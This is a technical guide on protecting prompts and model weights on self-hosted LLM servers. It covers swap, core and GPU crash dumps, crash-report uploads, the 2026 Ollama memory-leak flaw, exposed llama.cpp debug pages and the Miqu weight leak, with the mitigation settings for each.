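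The `MemorySwapMax=0` setting goes in the `[Service]` section of a service's systemd configuration. *systemd.resource-control(5)* defines it as an absolute limit on the swap that the service's processes may use. The limit also covers any helper processes that the service starts, which suits Ollama because it runs models in separate processes. The chat page and its database also hold conversations in memory, so they need the same limit. An administrator can put all these services in one systemd slice, a group of services that share limits, and set the limit once for the slice. Docker containers usually run outside the Docker service's group, so they need their own limit. Giving a container the same value for `--memory` and `--memory-swap` stops it from using swap.

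Locking memory is less practical. A program can lock all its current and future memory, but according to *mlock(2)*, Linux removes the locks when the process starts a different program. An operator therefore can't lock memory in a startup script and then launch llama.cpp from it. The developers would have to add the locking call, and a service without special privileges would also need a higher locking limit. If the program locks all its mapped files too, 59 GiB of weights have to fit in RAM, though one option locks only the pages a program has used. Provos rejected locking as a general solution because developers have to rewrite their programs and the system can no longer move stale memory out of RAM.

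For random-key swap, the entry in `/etc/crypttab` looks like this, with the partition's real identifier filled in:

`cryptswap /dev/disk/by-partuuid/<identifier> /dev/urandom swap,cipher=aes-xts-plain64,size=512`

`/etc/fstab` must then list `/dev/mapper/cryptswap` as the swap device. The `swap` option in the `/etc/crypttab` entry makes the system format the partition at every start, so a wrong identifier can destroy another partition's data. The partition identifier is safer than a name such as `/dev/sda3`, which can change when someone adds a drive.

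Linux has two kinds of compressed swap, zram and zswap. zram keeps swapped pages in memory and writes nothing to disk unless an administrator assigns it a backing disk. zswap is a cache in front of ordinary swap, and by default it may write its pages to disk. Setting `MemoryZSwapWriteback=no` prevents this for one service. English text compresses well, but KV caches consist of numbers with little repetition, so zram probably saves little of the memory that idle conversations occupy.

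On Windows, the `fsutil` command encrypts the paging file, Windows' version of swap. BitLocker also protects the file if it is on an encrypted drive. A separate policy clears the paging file at shutdown, but a thief can prevent this by pulling the plug, which is the weakness Provos identified. On a Mac, the command `sysctl vm.swapusage` shows whether swap is encrypted.

### A server that runs out of memory

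Suppose the law firm's server has 32 GiB of ordinary memory and runs its model on a GPU. One night a job starts to index scanned documents:

| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| Operating system, chat page and database | 8 GiB |
| llama.cpp's working memory | 4 GiB |
| llama.cpp's prompt cache, when full | 8 GiB |
| Indexing job | 14 GiB |
| Total | 34 GiB |

The server is 2 GiB short of memory. With swap enabled, the kernel drops cached files and then swaps out at least 2 GiB of anonymous memory that hasn't been used for a while. At night, that could easily be three idle conversations of 10,000 tokens each, which would still be on the disk after the job finishes.

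Without swap, the kernel can free memory only by dropping cached files. These include parts of running programs, which it soon has to read from the disk again, so the whole server slows down. When this no longer frees enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory killer ends a process, usually the one using the most. At 14 GiB, that would probably be the indexing job. But if the job consists of four smaller processes, llama.cpp is the largest at 12 GiB and would probably be killed instead, so users would lose the answers they were waiting for.

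Setting `MemorySwapMax=0` for llama.cpp alone leads to a similar choice. According to the kernel documentation quoted in the forum question *how does memory max swap work in linuxs cgroup v2*, a group that has reached its swap limit can't swap out any more anonymous memory. The kernel then has to take memory from other services, and if that doesn't free enough, it kills a process.

The firm could avoid the shortage by shrinking the prompt cache. `--cache-ram 4096` limits it to 4 GiB, which brings the total down to 30 GiB and still leaves room for five conversations of 10,000 tokens. `--cache-ram 0` turns the cache off and removes a large store of old prompts from memory, but returning users wait longer. The firm could also set `MemoryMax=14G` for the indexing job. If the job tries to use more, the out-of-memory killer ends a process in that service rather than llama.cpp.

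These limits work best with llama.cpp build b9908 or later. According to the release note *server: enforce prompt cache RAM limit*, the cache used to keep at least one conversation even if it was over the limit, and it removed old ones only after saving a new one. A single conversation that filled gpt-oss-120b's context could therefore have put 9 GiB into a 4 GiB cache.

Running without swap is reasonable on a dedicated server with plenty of spare memory and a strict memory limit on each service. Encrypted swap is better on a machine that also does other work. A memory shortage then slows the server but is less likely to stop it, and a thief can't read anything on the swap partition. The firm can still set `MemorySwapMax=0` for llama.cpp to keep its memory out of swap. The kernel will then swap out more of the indexing job's memory, which is full of scanned client documents, so the swap partition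 still needs encryption.

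## Crash dumps that preserve a program's memory

When a program crashes, Linux can write nearly all of its working memory to one file, called a core dump, even if the server has no swap or never runs short of memory. Developers open this file in a debugger to see what the program was doing. On an AI server, it can contain every conversation that was still in memory.

Many distributions pass the dump to a core-dump handler, which saves it and controls who can read it. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux use systemd-coredump, and Ubuntu uses Apport. In 2025 researchers found ways to make both handlers let users read dumps they should not have access to.

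### Two handlers that trusted a process number

*Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025), an advisory from the security company Qualys, describes similar flaws in systemd-coredump (CVE-2025-4598) and Apport (CVE-2025-5054). Both concern programs that run with more rights than the person who starts them. Qualys used unix_chkpwd, which checks passwords. Any user can start it, but it reads a file of password hashes that ordinary users can't open. If it crashes at the right moment, its dump contains those hashes, so only an administrator should be able to read the dump.

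The handlers looked up the crashed program by its process number, and the attack changed which program had that number:

1. The attacker starts unix_chkpwd and makes it crash after it has read the hashes.
2. The kernel starts the handler and sends it the program's memory.
3. Before the handler checks whose program crashed, the attacker kills the crashed process and gets an ordinary process to take over its number.
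4. The handler looks up the number, finds an ordinary process belonging to the attacker, and lets the attacker read the dump.

Apport differs in the last step. The replacement process runs in an isolated environment that the attacker controls, and Apport forwards the dump there.

Qualys recovered password hashes on Ubuntu 24.04 and on Fedora 40 and 41. An attacker can test password guesses against a hash for as long as they like. A second attack on systemd-coredump didn't need the race. It targeted services that start with full administrator rights and then switch to a user's account, with secrets from the earlier stage still in memory. The kernel marks such processes with a flag, which systemd-coredump ignored. Qualys crashed such processes and obtained half of a server's private SSH key, more password hashes and other users' scheduled jobs.

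The fix makes the handlers check the flag before they give an ordinary user access, and it lets the kernel pass them a reference to the crashed process that doesn't change if another process takes its number. The Linux Programmer's Manual lists this reference as available since Linux 6.16. Christian Brauner, who wrote it, backported the fix to all stable kernel series, according to van der Waa (2025) in a reply on the same mailing list. For machines that couldn't be updated immediately, Qualys suggested setting `/proc/sys/fs/suid_dumpable` to 0, which stops dumps from these privileged programs.

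In *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, Galland (2025) rates the flaws' severity at 4.7 out of 10 because an attacker needs local access and the attack is complex. Debian wasn't vulnerable by default because it installs no crash-dump handler. An up-to-date server should no longer have either flaw. But Qualys also lists a 2022 flaw in systemd-coredump and four earlier attacks on Apport that reused process numbers, so more flaws may well be found.

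None of this involved an AI server. The race probably wouldn't have worked on a typical llama.cpp service either, because the attacker has to kill the crashed program, and ordinary users can't kill a service that runs under another account. But a dump from an AI server also contains whatever was in memory, and its secrecy depends on the handler working correctly after a crash.

Prompts can be exposed even when systemd-coredump correctly decides who can read a dump. The full Qualys advisory explains that systemd-coredump gives users access to dumps of their own unprivileged programs, although Qualys's shorter summary (2025) describes dumps as restricted to administrators by default. If llama.cpp runs under the lawyer's account, a malicious editor plugin under that account can crash it and read the prompts from the dump. Blocking programs from reading each other's memory doesn't prevent this,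 because the plugin only has to open a file. Running llama.cpp under a dedicated system account prevents it, because systemd-coredump doesn't give system accounts this access.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

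Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) names a crash dump as the most probable source of the stolen key. According to this account, part of the system that used the key crashed in April 2021. Microsoft's software should have kept the key out of the dump, but a timing error let it through. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, where scanning tools missed the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft.

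The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, does not accept this explanation as established in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and never found a dump containing the key. In November 2023, Microsoft told the Board that it had realised this soon after publishing its account, but it did not correct the account until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how the hackers got the key. Microsoft still thinks that the key left the secure environment by mistake and that the hackers found it in the debugging environment.

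Theft through a crash dump is therefore unconfirmed, but the episode does show that a large company with an isolated network had no rule against moving dumps out of it. Microsoft now prohibits this and has acknowledged limitations in the tools that scan for secrets. Those tools can look for the known format of a key, but a client's contract has no fixed format, so scanning is a poor way to make an AI server's dump safe to share.

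### What a dump of llama.cpp contains

Linux sorts a program's memory into types and uses a number, the sum of the values below, to record which types go into a dump. The Linux Programmer's Manual gives the default as 33 in hexadecimal, or 51:

1 (private anonymous memory) + 2 (shared anonymous memory) + 16 (headers of program files) + 32 (private huge pages) = 51

The values 4 and 8, which stand for mapped files, are missing from the sum. A debugger can usually read those contents from the original files, so copying them into the dump would waste space. For llama.cpp, this has the following result:

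| Data | In a default Linux dump |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers, including leftover copies | Yes |
| Idle conversations in the prompt cache | Yes |
| Weights mapped from a file | No |
| Weights loaded into ordinary memory without mapping | Yes |
| Weights and KV cache in GPU memory | No |

Ibrahim and colleagues searched live memory and did not test crash dumps. But they found leftover prompts in a type of memory that a default dump includes, so a dump taken at the same moment would very probably contain those prompts.

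In the earlier example of a law firm's server, llama.cpp uses up to 12 GiB of ordinary memory, so its dump could be that large. If the firm ran gpt-oss-120b on the CPU without memory mapping, the 59 GiB of weights would bring the total to about 71 GiB. systemd's *coredump.conf(5)* gives a default limit of 32 GiB for a saved dump, but a larger dump can still leave a truncated file containing some of the prompts or weights.

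systemd also lets dumps take up 10% of the disk before it deletes old ones to save space. On a 2 TB disk, this leaves room for about 15 dumps of 12 GiB, though a separate time limit normally removes them sooner. Running llama.cpp in a container doesn't keep its dumps there. By default, systemd saves them on the host, so they remain after someone deletes the container.

An invalid memory access produces a dump, and so does a failed internal check in llama.cpp, which aborts the program. The out-of-memory killer doesn't produce one, because the signal it uses ends a program without a dump. Ibrahim and colleagues ran llama.cpp's model-file reader more than 12 million times in 24 hours, mostly on deliberately altered files, and it never crashed. That result is reassuring about loading models, but it doesn't cover crashes while the program handles prompts, because the reader finishes before anyone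 sends one.

The made-up-word test also works for crash dumps. After sending a prompt containing the word to a test server, an administrator can crash llama.cpp by running `kill -SEGV` with its process number. On a system with systemd-coredump, `coredumpctl dump <process number> | strings | grep <word>` searches the dump for the word.

### Dumps of GPU memory

An ordinary core dump leaves out the GPU's own memory, but NVIDIA's CUDA software can also save it. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* lists GPU dumps as off by default. Once enabled, they include all the GPU memory the software can access unless restricted.

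On Senges's server, the GPU holds 59 GiB of weights and has nearly 35 GiB reserved for the KV cache. A full dump could therefore be about 94 GiB and contain the saved keys and values of up to four users, along with the model needed to interpret them. If a vendor supplied the weights encrypted, the dump would contain them decrypted.

*CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025) explains how vLLM's developers use GPU core dumps to find faulty GPU code. They consider a full dump impractical because a large model can produce hundreds of gigabytes. They enable GPU dumps with `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION=1` but leave out the memory contents by setting `CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS` to a comma-separated list of five flags. Four of them, `skip_global_memory`, `skip_shared_memory`, `skip_local_memory` and `skip_constbank_memory`, exclude different kinds of GPU memory. The fifth, `skip_nonrelocated_elf_images`,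 excludes some of the GPU program's code.

The smaller file still identifies the GPU function that failed. In one case, the developers used it to find a function containing a wrong assumption about a new model's design, after the ordinary error message had pointed to unrelated code. A file of tens of gigabytes almost certainly contains weights or conversations, so anyone who uses these flags should check the file's size.

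When this feature is on, a GPU error also aborts the main program by default, which can trigger an ordinary core dump containing readable prompts. The `skip_abort` flag prevents the abort, but Kaichao You warns that it can hide the error and leave the program running with corrupted data. It is safer to let the program abort and block the ordinary dump.

systemd's dump settings don't cover the GPU file, because CUDA writes it directly, normally to the program's working directory. Debugging instructions often choose a permanent directory instead, so that the file survives when a container stops. Nothing then deletes it automatically unless the operator sets up a job to do so.

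vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes a related option for a server that has frozen but not crashed. It creates a named pipe, a special file through which programs pass data, and writing to the pipe triggers a GPU dump. Operators should remove all these settings when they finish debugging. Kaichao You advises against enabling GPU dumps in production anyway, because they slow the GPU, and recommends them only once someone can reproduce the fault.

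### Whole-system dumps and reports to vendors

If the Linux kernel itself crashes, a tool called kdump can save the machine's memory. It starts a small second kernel in a reserved part of memory, and that kernel writes the dump to a disk or another server. Red Hat and Debian systems normally run kdump's filter at level 31, which removes most prompts and weights by leaving out empty pages, free memory, cached files and the memory of ordinary programs. A lower level such as 17 leaves out only empty and free pages, so the dump would include prompts and weights.

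Level 31 keeps the kernel's own memory, including network buffers that can contain parts of recent requests. Those requests are readable if the chat page sends them to llama.cpp without encryption. The kernel also holds the volume key for an encrypted disk while the disk is unlocked, so someone who gets the dump may be able to extract the key and decrypt the whole disk.

The second kernel starts without access to the encrypted disk, so an administrator may save dumps to an unencrypted partition on the same drive. A thief who took the drive could then find the disk's encryption key in a dump. Sending the dumps over an encrypted connection to another server, which stores them on its own encrypted disk, avoids this.

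A complete Windows system dump contains everything in ordinary memory, including prompts. The default "automatic" type saves mainly kernel memory. Windows Error Reporting handles crashes of individual programs and can send reports to Microsoft. If an administrator allows optional diagnostic data, these reports can contain memory contents, which may include part of the document a person was working on.

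Apport collects stack traces, logs and package details for Ubuntu's developers, and the reports may include personal data, according to Qualys's summary. By default, Apport doesn't create reports for programs from outside Ubuntu's packages, so it usually creates none for a copy of llama.cpp that the operator compiled. But the web server in front of llama.cpp handles the same prompts and probably comes from a package. On desktop editions, a separate service called whoopsie can upload the reports.

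An error report that sends a prompt outside the organisation defeats much of the purpose of running the model locally. Organisations should therefore turn off automatic uploads of error reports on an AI server, even if they allow them on other machines.

### Settings that prevent dumps

The usual way to prevent core dumps on Linux is to set their maximum size to zero, with `LimitCORE=0` in a service's systemd configuration. This works if the kernel writes the dump to a file itself. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual, the kernel doesn't enforce the limit when it sends the dump to a handler, but it can pass the handler the limit. systemd-coredump doesn't save the dump if the limit is zero. Apport can still put a compressed dump in its crash report, so Ubuntu needs a separate setting.

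systemd's `Storage=none` is easy to misunderstand. systemd has to write a dump to disk before it can extract a stack trace, so with this setting alone it writes the whole dump and then deletes it. On a solid-state drive, the prompts may remain in the flash memory. Adding `ProcessSizeMax=0` prevents the temporary copy as well and leaves only a log entry about the crash.

| Control | Setting | What can still happen |
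|---|---|---|
| No dumps from one service | `LimitCORE=0` | Other services and some handlers can still save dumps |
| No dumps saved by systemd | `Storage=none` and `ProcessSizeMax=0` in `/etc/systemd/coredump.conf` | systemd logs the crash |
| No Apport reports | `enabled=0` in `/etc/default/apport`, then a restart | The kernel may write a dump if the service has no size limit |
| No Linux kernel dumps | `systemctl disable --now kdump`, or `kdump-tools` on Ubuntu and Debian | Program dumps continue |
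| No GPU dumps | Remove the `CUDA_ENABLE_` core-dump variables and restart the program | Ordinary dumps continue |
| No Windows system dumps | Set `CrashDumpEnabled` to 0 under `HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Control\CrashControl` | Program dumps continue |
| No Windows error reports | `Disable-WindowsErrorReporting` in PowerShell | Local program dumps continue if someone has turned them on |

Windows controls local program dumps separately, through a registry key called `LocalDumps`. They are off by default, but a developer may have enabled them to debug an earlier problem, so it is worth checking that the key doesn't exist.

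An operator can exclude anonymous memory from a Linux dump with systemd's `CoredumpFilter=` setting. That would keep prompts out, but it would also remove the program's stack and most of the data a debugger needs, leaving a dump that is safe but nearly useless for debugging. A program can also mark particular regions with `MADV_DONTDUMP`, which tells the kernel to omit them. llama.cpp's developers could do this for the prompt cache, and a vendor could do it for decrypted weights. It would be less effective for the text of prompts, because llama.cpp leaves copies in so many places.

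None of these settings deletes existing dumps. `coredumpctl list` shows the ones systemd recorded. An administrator should also look in `/var/crash`, in `/var/lib/apport/coredump` on Ubuntu, and in any directory named in the GPU settings. Backups may contain more copies.

### Finding faults without keeping conversations

Operators have a good reason to keep dumps on. If llama.cpp crashes once a week under heavy use, a log entry with the time of the crash won't help a developer fix it. A dump can show the exact state that caused the problem, and the next chance to capture it may be a week away.

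A stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed, is often enough to diagnose the crash. It normally contains function names and addresses, not prompts. systemd can log one if the operator uses `Storage=none`, keeps the default `ProcessSizeMax` and doesn't set the core limit to zero. The temporary dump still reaches the disk, so the disk has to be encrypted. The trace is more useful if the program includes debugging information. The standard version of vLLM leaves this information out of its GPU code, so the operator has to compile that code with an extra option to include it.

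Developers can also try to reproduce the crash on a test server with invented prompts. The request log recommended earlier, which records times and models but no text, would help more if it also recorded prompt lengths. A crash caused by long prompts or several simultaneous users is then fairly easy to reproduce, though one caused by an unusual character in a scanned contract may not be.

If the crash happens only with the real contract, the firm can restart llama.cpp on an isolated machine, turn on dumps and send that one request with the client's permission. The dump will contain the contract but not other users' conversations from that day.

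For crashes that nobody can reproduce, the operator can encrypt each dump before it reaches the disk. Linux sends the dump to the handler as a stream of data, so a small script can replace the normal handler and pass the stream to an encryption tool such as age:

`kernel.core_pattern=|/usr/local/sbin/save-core %P %t`

The script needs one main command, in which `$1` is the process number and `$2` is the time of the crash:

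`/usr/bin/age -r <public key> -o /var/lib/encrypted-cores/$1-$2.age`

The operator keeps the private key on another machine, as with the encrypted archive of required records, so someone who steals the disk or later takes over the server can't read the dumps. The script can make every file readable only by an administrator, so it doesn't need to determine which user owns the crashed program, the step that went wrong in the two handlers. A scheduled job should delete the files after a few days. Developers should decrypt dumps only on a machine as well protected as the server, to avoid the mistake of moving them somewhere more convenient, which Microsoft now forbids.

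Dumps also delay recovery, because the crashed program can't fully exit until the kernel finishes writing its memory. At 1 GiB per second, a 12 GiB dump adds about 12 seconds before llama.cpp can restart and reload the model. A small office with no one to analyse dumps should turn them off for every service, including the chat page and its database, and enable the encrypted handler only if crashes keep happening.

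## The 2026 Ollama flaw that copied server memory into model files

Reading a core dump normally requires an account on the server and a program that has crashed. In 2026, a flaw in Ollama let strangers on the network get much the same material without an account or a crash. They could send Ollama a faulty model file, make it copy part of its memory into a new model file, and have it send them the new file.

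Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, describes it in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Ollama 0.17.1 fixes it.

### A model file that declared too much

The header of a GGUF file gives the shape of each block of numbers in the model. For example, a 3 × 3 × 3 block has 27 numbers. Ollama can convert an uploaded model to a different numerical precision, usually to make it smaller. Before version 0.17.1, the conversion code used the declared shape to calculate how many numbers to read, but didn't check that the file contained that many.

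If a file declared a million numbers but held only a thousand, Ollama read the thousand and then kept reading whatever came next in its memory. It converted those extra bytes as if they were weights and saved them to disk as part of the new model.

Ollama's developers wrote the conversion code in Go, which normally stops a program that reads past the end of a buffer. The code bypassed this protection by using Go's "unsafe" package, according to *Bleeding Llama* (2026), Cyera's full report as copied in the GCVE vulnerability database. Most conversions would have garbled the stolen text, but Cyera found one that preserved it.

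In Cyera's demonstration, three people were using a model on a test server when the attack began. The faulty file declared a million numbers. These take up a few megabytes, enough space for dozens of copies of the lawyer's 40 kB contract. The resulting model file contained users' prompts, instructions given to other models, and server settings. An attacker could repeat the attack to collect more.

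An attacker could get the file out without exploiting another flaw. Ollama can export models to a registry, a server that stores models for others to download, and the attacker could choose the registry. Ollama itself required no login at any stage.

The fix compares each block's declared position and size with the file's length, and the conversion code checks the length again before it reads.

### A fix without a warning

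Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. On 25 February, Ollama's developers acknowledged it, shared a fix and asked Cyera to apply for a CVE number. Mondoo, a security company, says version 0.17.1 was released on 24 February and that its release notes listed new features but no security fix. Cyera warned Ollama on 26 February that users wouldn't know the update was urgent.

Cyera asked MITRE, which runs the CVE system, for an identifier on 2 March and still had none on 26 April. It then applied to Echo, another organisation that can assign them, and received one two days later. Cyera published its findings on 2 May, and MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), followed on 4 May. For about nine weeks, anyone could study the corrected code and work out the flaw in the old version, while administrators had no particular reason to update.

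Jeremy Brown also reported what is very probably the same flaw. He found it with the help of AI, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), and the center notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did. The center couldn't reach the developers, so it reported in its public note of 22 April, eight weeks after version 0.17.1 came out, that no patch was available. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757*, the record for Brown's report, lists the older version 0.13.5 as affected.

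If two researchers found the flaw within about a week of each other, an attacker could have found it too.

### What could leak, and whether anyone used it

Cyera and MITRE list the following material as at risk:

- users' prompts and conversation histories
- system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model
- environment variables, which are settings passed to a program at startup and often include keys for other services
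- source code, file contents and other tool output, if a coding assistant such as Claude Code uses the server

Old prompts can stay in memory after the model answers, as they do in llama.cpp, so the attacker could still recover them after the lawyer had finished working. But the flaw exposed only the memory of Ollama's main server process. It gave no direct access to chat histories on disk or to the disk's encryption key, which the kernel holds. It probably didn't expose the KV cache either, because Ollama runs models in separate processes.

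There seem to be no public reports of an attack on a real victim. In MITRE's record, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 4 May, lists exploitation as "none". Action1's *CVE-2026-7482*, an undated page from a company that sells patching software, also reports no verified evidence of attacks.

CISA's assessment is only mildly reassuring. The agency made it on the day the record appeared, and many owners wouldn't notice an attack because it doesn't have to interrupt the service.

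Strangers have been using the model functions of open Ollama servers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that the security company Rapid7 examined the model lists of 7,675 such servers on 10 November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them. On 1,817 servers, the list included models loaded from a bare network address. Some of the strangers' entries had been there since June.

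On 55 servers, model names contained encoded file paths, including the path of Linux's password file. The names resemble attempts to exploit Probllama, an older Ollama flaw, but they don't show that anyone obtained the files. Nothing in the scan points specifically to Bleeding Llama, and Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running.

### Session data in the model store

With Bleeding Llama, session data can also end up in the model store, the directory where Ollama keeps its models. Most operators who download public models have no reason to treat that directory as confidential. After an attack, it could hold a file with pieces of client conversations, even if a firewall had blocked the file's export.

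The usual clean-up would miss this file. A job that deletes chats after 30 days doesn't touch models, and a backup job that skips known public weights may still copy an unfamiliar model and keep it for a year. Searching the store for a made-up word may not work either, because Ollama has converted the stolen text as if it were numbers, and Cyera had to reverse the conversion to read it.

A more reliable check is to compare the store regularly with a list of approved models and their SHA-256 digests. If an unknown model turns up, the administrator should save a copy somewhere secure before deleting it, since it may show exactly which conversations leaked. Finding no unknown models doesn't prove that no attack happened, because an attacker can delete the model after exporting it. Ollama's server log may still show requests to create or export models, along with the caller's address.

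### From 7,675 servers to 300,000

Cyera put the number of Ollama servers exposed to the internet at about 300,000, but other counts are much lower. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108. Censys' earlier *Ollama Drama* found 10,600, and UpGuard (2025), which monitors security risks, reported about 20,000.

| Source | Ollama servers | Method |
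|---|---|---|
| Censys, earlier count | 10,600 | High-confidence matches on all ports |
| UpGuard, 2025 | About 20,000 | Servers exposed at the time |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, January 2026 | 175,108 | All hosts seen over 293 days |
| Cyera, May 2026 | About 300,000 | Not explained |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 4 July 2026 | 32,723 | Results from the search engine Shodan on one day |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026, reported by Cornelißen | 7,675 | One scan that examined model lists |

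The SentinelLABS figure is high largely because it is cumulative. About 63,000 hosts (36%) appeared only once in the 293 days. Many were on home or office connections, whose addresses can change, so the same machine may have been counted several times. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations, a number much closer to the one-day counts.

Scanning methods also affect the counts. More than a quarter of the servers Censys found were on ports other than Ollama's usual one, so a scan of only that port would miss them. Rapid7's figure may be low because it used a stricter definition of "open", or because some owners have closed their servers since July.

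Tens of thousands at any one time is therefore a better estimate than 300,000. The lower estimate still includes updated servers, which aren't vulnerable to Bleeding Llama. It also leaves out servers that only an office's own staff and devices can reach, though any of those people or devices could have carried out the attack.

Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from any machine by default, whereas MITRE and SentinelLABS say it accepts them only from the machine it runs on. Docker may explain the difference. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's example Docker command makes the port reachable from other machines, and that Docker's traffic bypasses rules set in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. An administrator who blocked the port in ufw could still have a server that other machines can reach.

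### llama.cpp servers that showed their prompts

llama.cpp servers are much rarer on the open internet. UpGuard found about 400 at any given time in March 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues found 1,221 in July 2026. In UpGuard's survey, though, 117 of them let anyone read prompts without exploiting a flaw. llama.cpp has a debugging page, `/slots`, that could show the text each slot was working on. Its documentation advised against enabling the page in production, but these operators had left it open without a key.

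Most of the prompts were harmless. Fifty servers showed the same stock question about the uncertainty principle, and 44 showed no prompt at all. Three servers ran long sexual roleplays, and UpGuard's main concern was that some of the scenarios involved fictional children. UpGuard found no corporate data.

UpGuard read the `/slots` page on two of the busiest servers once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages. On a law firm's server, the same method could have captured most of a day's questions. An operator can check for this exposure by opening `/slots` from another machine without a key while someone is using the model.

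### Twelve million tests that found no fault

Other programs that read GGUF files do not necessarily share the Bleeding Llama flaw. Ibrahim and colleagues tested llama.cpp's GGUF reader for this kind of fault and found none. They first wrote faulty files by hand, with wrong dimensions, sizes and positions, and llama.cpp rejected every one.

The 12 million automated runs used fuzzing, in which a tool alters valid files and builds on the changes that reach new parts of the code. Two other tools checked for memory errors, including reads that go past the end of a buffer without crashing the program.

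The fuzzing results don't conflict with Cyera's finding, because they concern different code. MITRE places the flaw in Ollama's own Go files, and the harmful read happened during conversion, after Ollama had accepted the model. The fuzzing covered llama.cpp's separate C++ reader. Ibrahim and colleagues used Ollama in other experiments, but they used version 0.20.5, which already had the fix.

The search also couldn't cover every possible input. A single 8-byte header field has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and 12 million runs can try less than a trillionth of them. A fuzzer doesn't need to try them all, because most lead to the same behaviour, but it can easily miss a fault that requires an exact combination of several fields. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite earlier flaws in llama.cpp's reader, one of which bypassed the fix for a previous flaw.

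Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports a flaw with a severity of 9.8 in another part of llama.cpp, the optional component that spreads a model over several machines. Build b12658, released on 24 November 2026, fixes it. An office that runs its model on one machine doesn't need this component and should leave it off.

### Why encryption could not help, and what could

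Even if the law firm had encrypted its disk and swap and turned off chat histories and core dumps, the lawyer's contract would still have been readable in Ollama's memory, because the program needs the text to process the request. Ollama could also still have exported the new model file, since disk encryption doesn't stop a running program from reading its own files. The encryption would have protected the leftover file only from someone who later stole the disk.

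Running Ollama under its own account wouldn't have stopped the attack either, since Ollama was reading its own memory.

Updating Ollama to version 0.17.1 or later removes the flaw. For servers that can't be updated immediately, MITRE recommends accepting connections only on a trusted network interface, putting a proxy that requires a login in front of the functions for creating and exporting models, and limiting outgoing connections. These measures are worth keeping after the update because they would also make a similar flaw harder to exploit.

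A login alone is too weak if all 50 lawyers have one. Staff need to send prompts, but only an administrator needs to upload, create or export models. The proxy should therefore block `/api/create`, `/api/push` and model uploads for everyone else. The CERT Coordination Center advises restricting or disabling model uploads. Lawyers would have to ask the administrator for a new model, a small inconvenience in an office that changes models a few times a year.

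Limiting outgoing connections can keep the file from leaving the server, although memory can still be copied into it. The server should be able to reach only the registries it needs, because blocking only the internet would still let someone inside the office send the file to their own laptop. Keeping keys for other services out of Ollama's environment variables also helps, so that a leak of its memory doesn't give an attacker access to those services.

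If strangers could reach a server before it was updated, Cyera advises replacing every key and password that might have been in memory. If a server contains unexplained models, Cornelißen recommends disconnecting it, saving the model list, the logs and, if possible, the whole disk, and then rebuilding it. Organisations covered by EU data-protection law generally have 72 hours to report a notifiable breach after learning of it. If personal data may have leaked, they should therefore involve their data-protection officer before the technical investigation is finished.

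## Proprietary weights on a customer's machine

Firewalls and updates keep outsiders away from a server's memory, but a vendor that installs a proprietary model on a customer's server also has to protect it from people with authorized access. The customer's administrators can normally read every file on the machine, and so can any employee they give access to. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model belonging to the French AI company Mistral.

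### The Miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unknown model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day, and early testers found that the model came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer for the leak. He described the files as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had trained from Meta's Llama 2.

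The user miqudev posted the model on Hugging Face as *miqu-1-70b*, in three GGUF files of 25.5 to 48.8 GB, each small enough to fit on a USB stick. All three were still there a year later. Mistral appeared to have no plans to have them removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, and Mensch only suggested on the page that the poster might consider attribution. Removing the files would have achieved little by then. Someone had already converted the model to another format, and others combined its layers with a second model's to make a larger one, which Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* page credits to the leak.

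Mensch didn't say how the customer stored the model, but disk encryption would not have prevented the leak, because it doesn't stop an employee who has permission to read the file.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or answers that lets the owner recognise a copy. If the vendor gives each customer a different pattern, it can also work out whose copy leaked. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral's watermark worked or whether it led the company to the customer. The watermark may have given Mistral proof of where the files came from, but it didn't stop anyone from running or building on them. It could have deterred the employee only if they knew about it.

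### RAND's five security levels

Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old. RAND's report on securing the weights of the most advanced models (2024) cites the leak as irreversible and explains why others could be much more serious. Weights are the product of a company's computing power, training data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also use the model without the vendor's restrictions or monitoring, which is a danger to the public if the model could help with, for example, a serious cyberattack.

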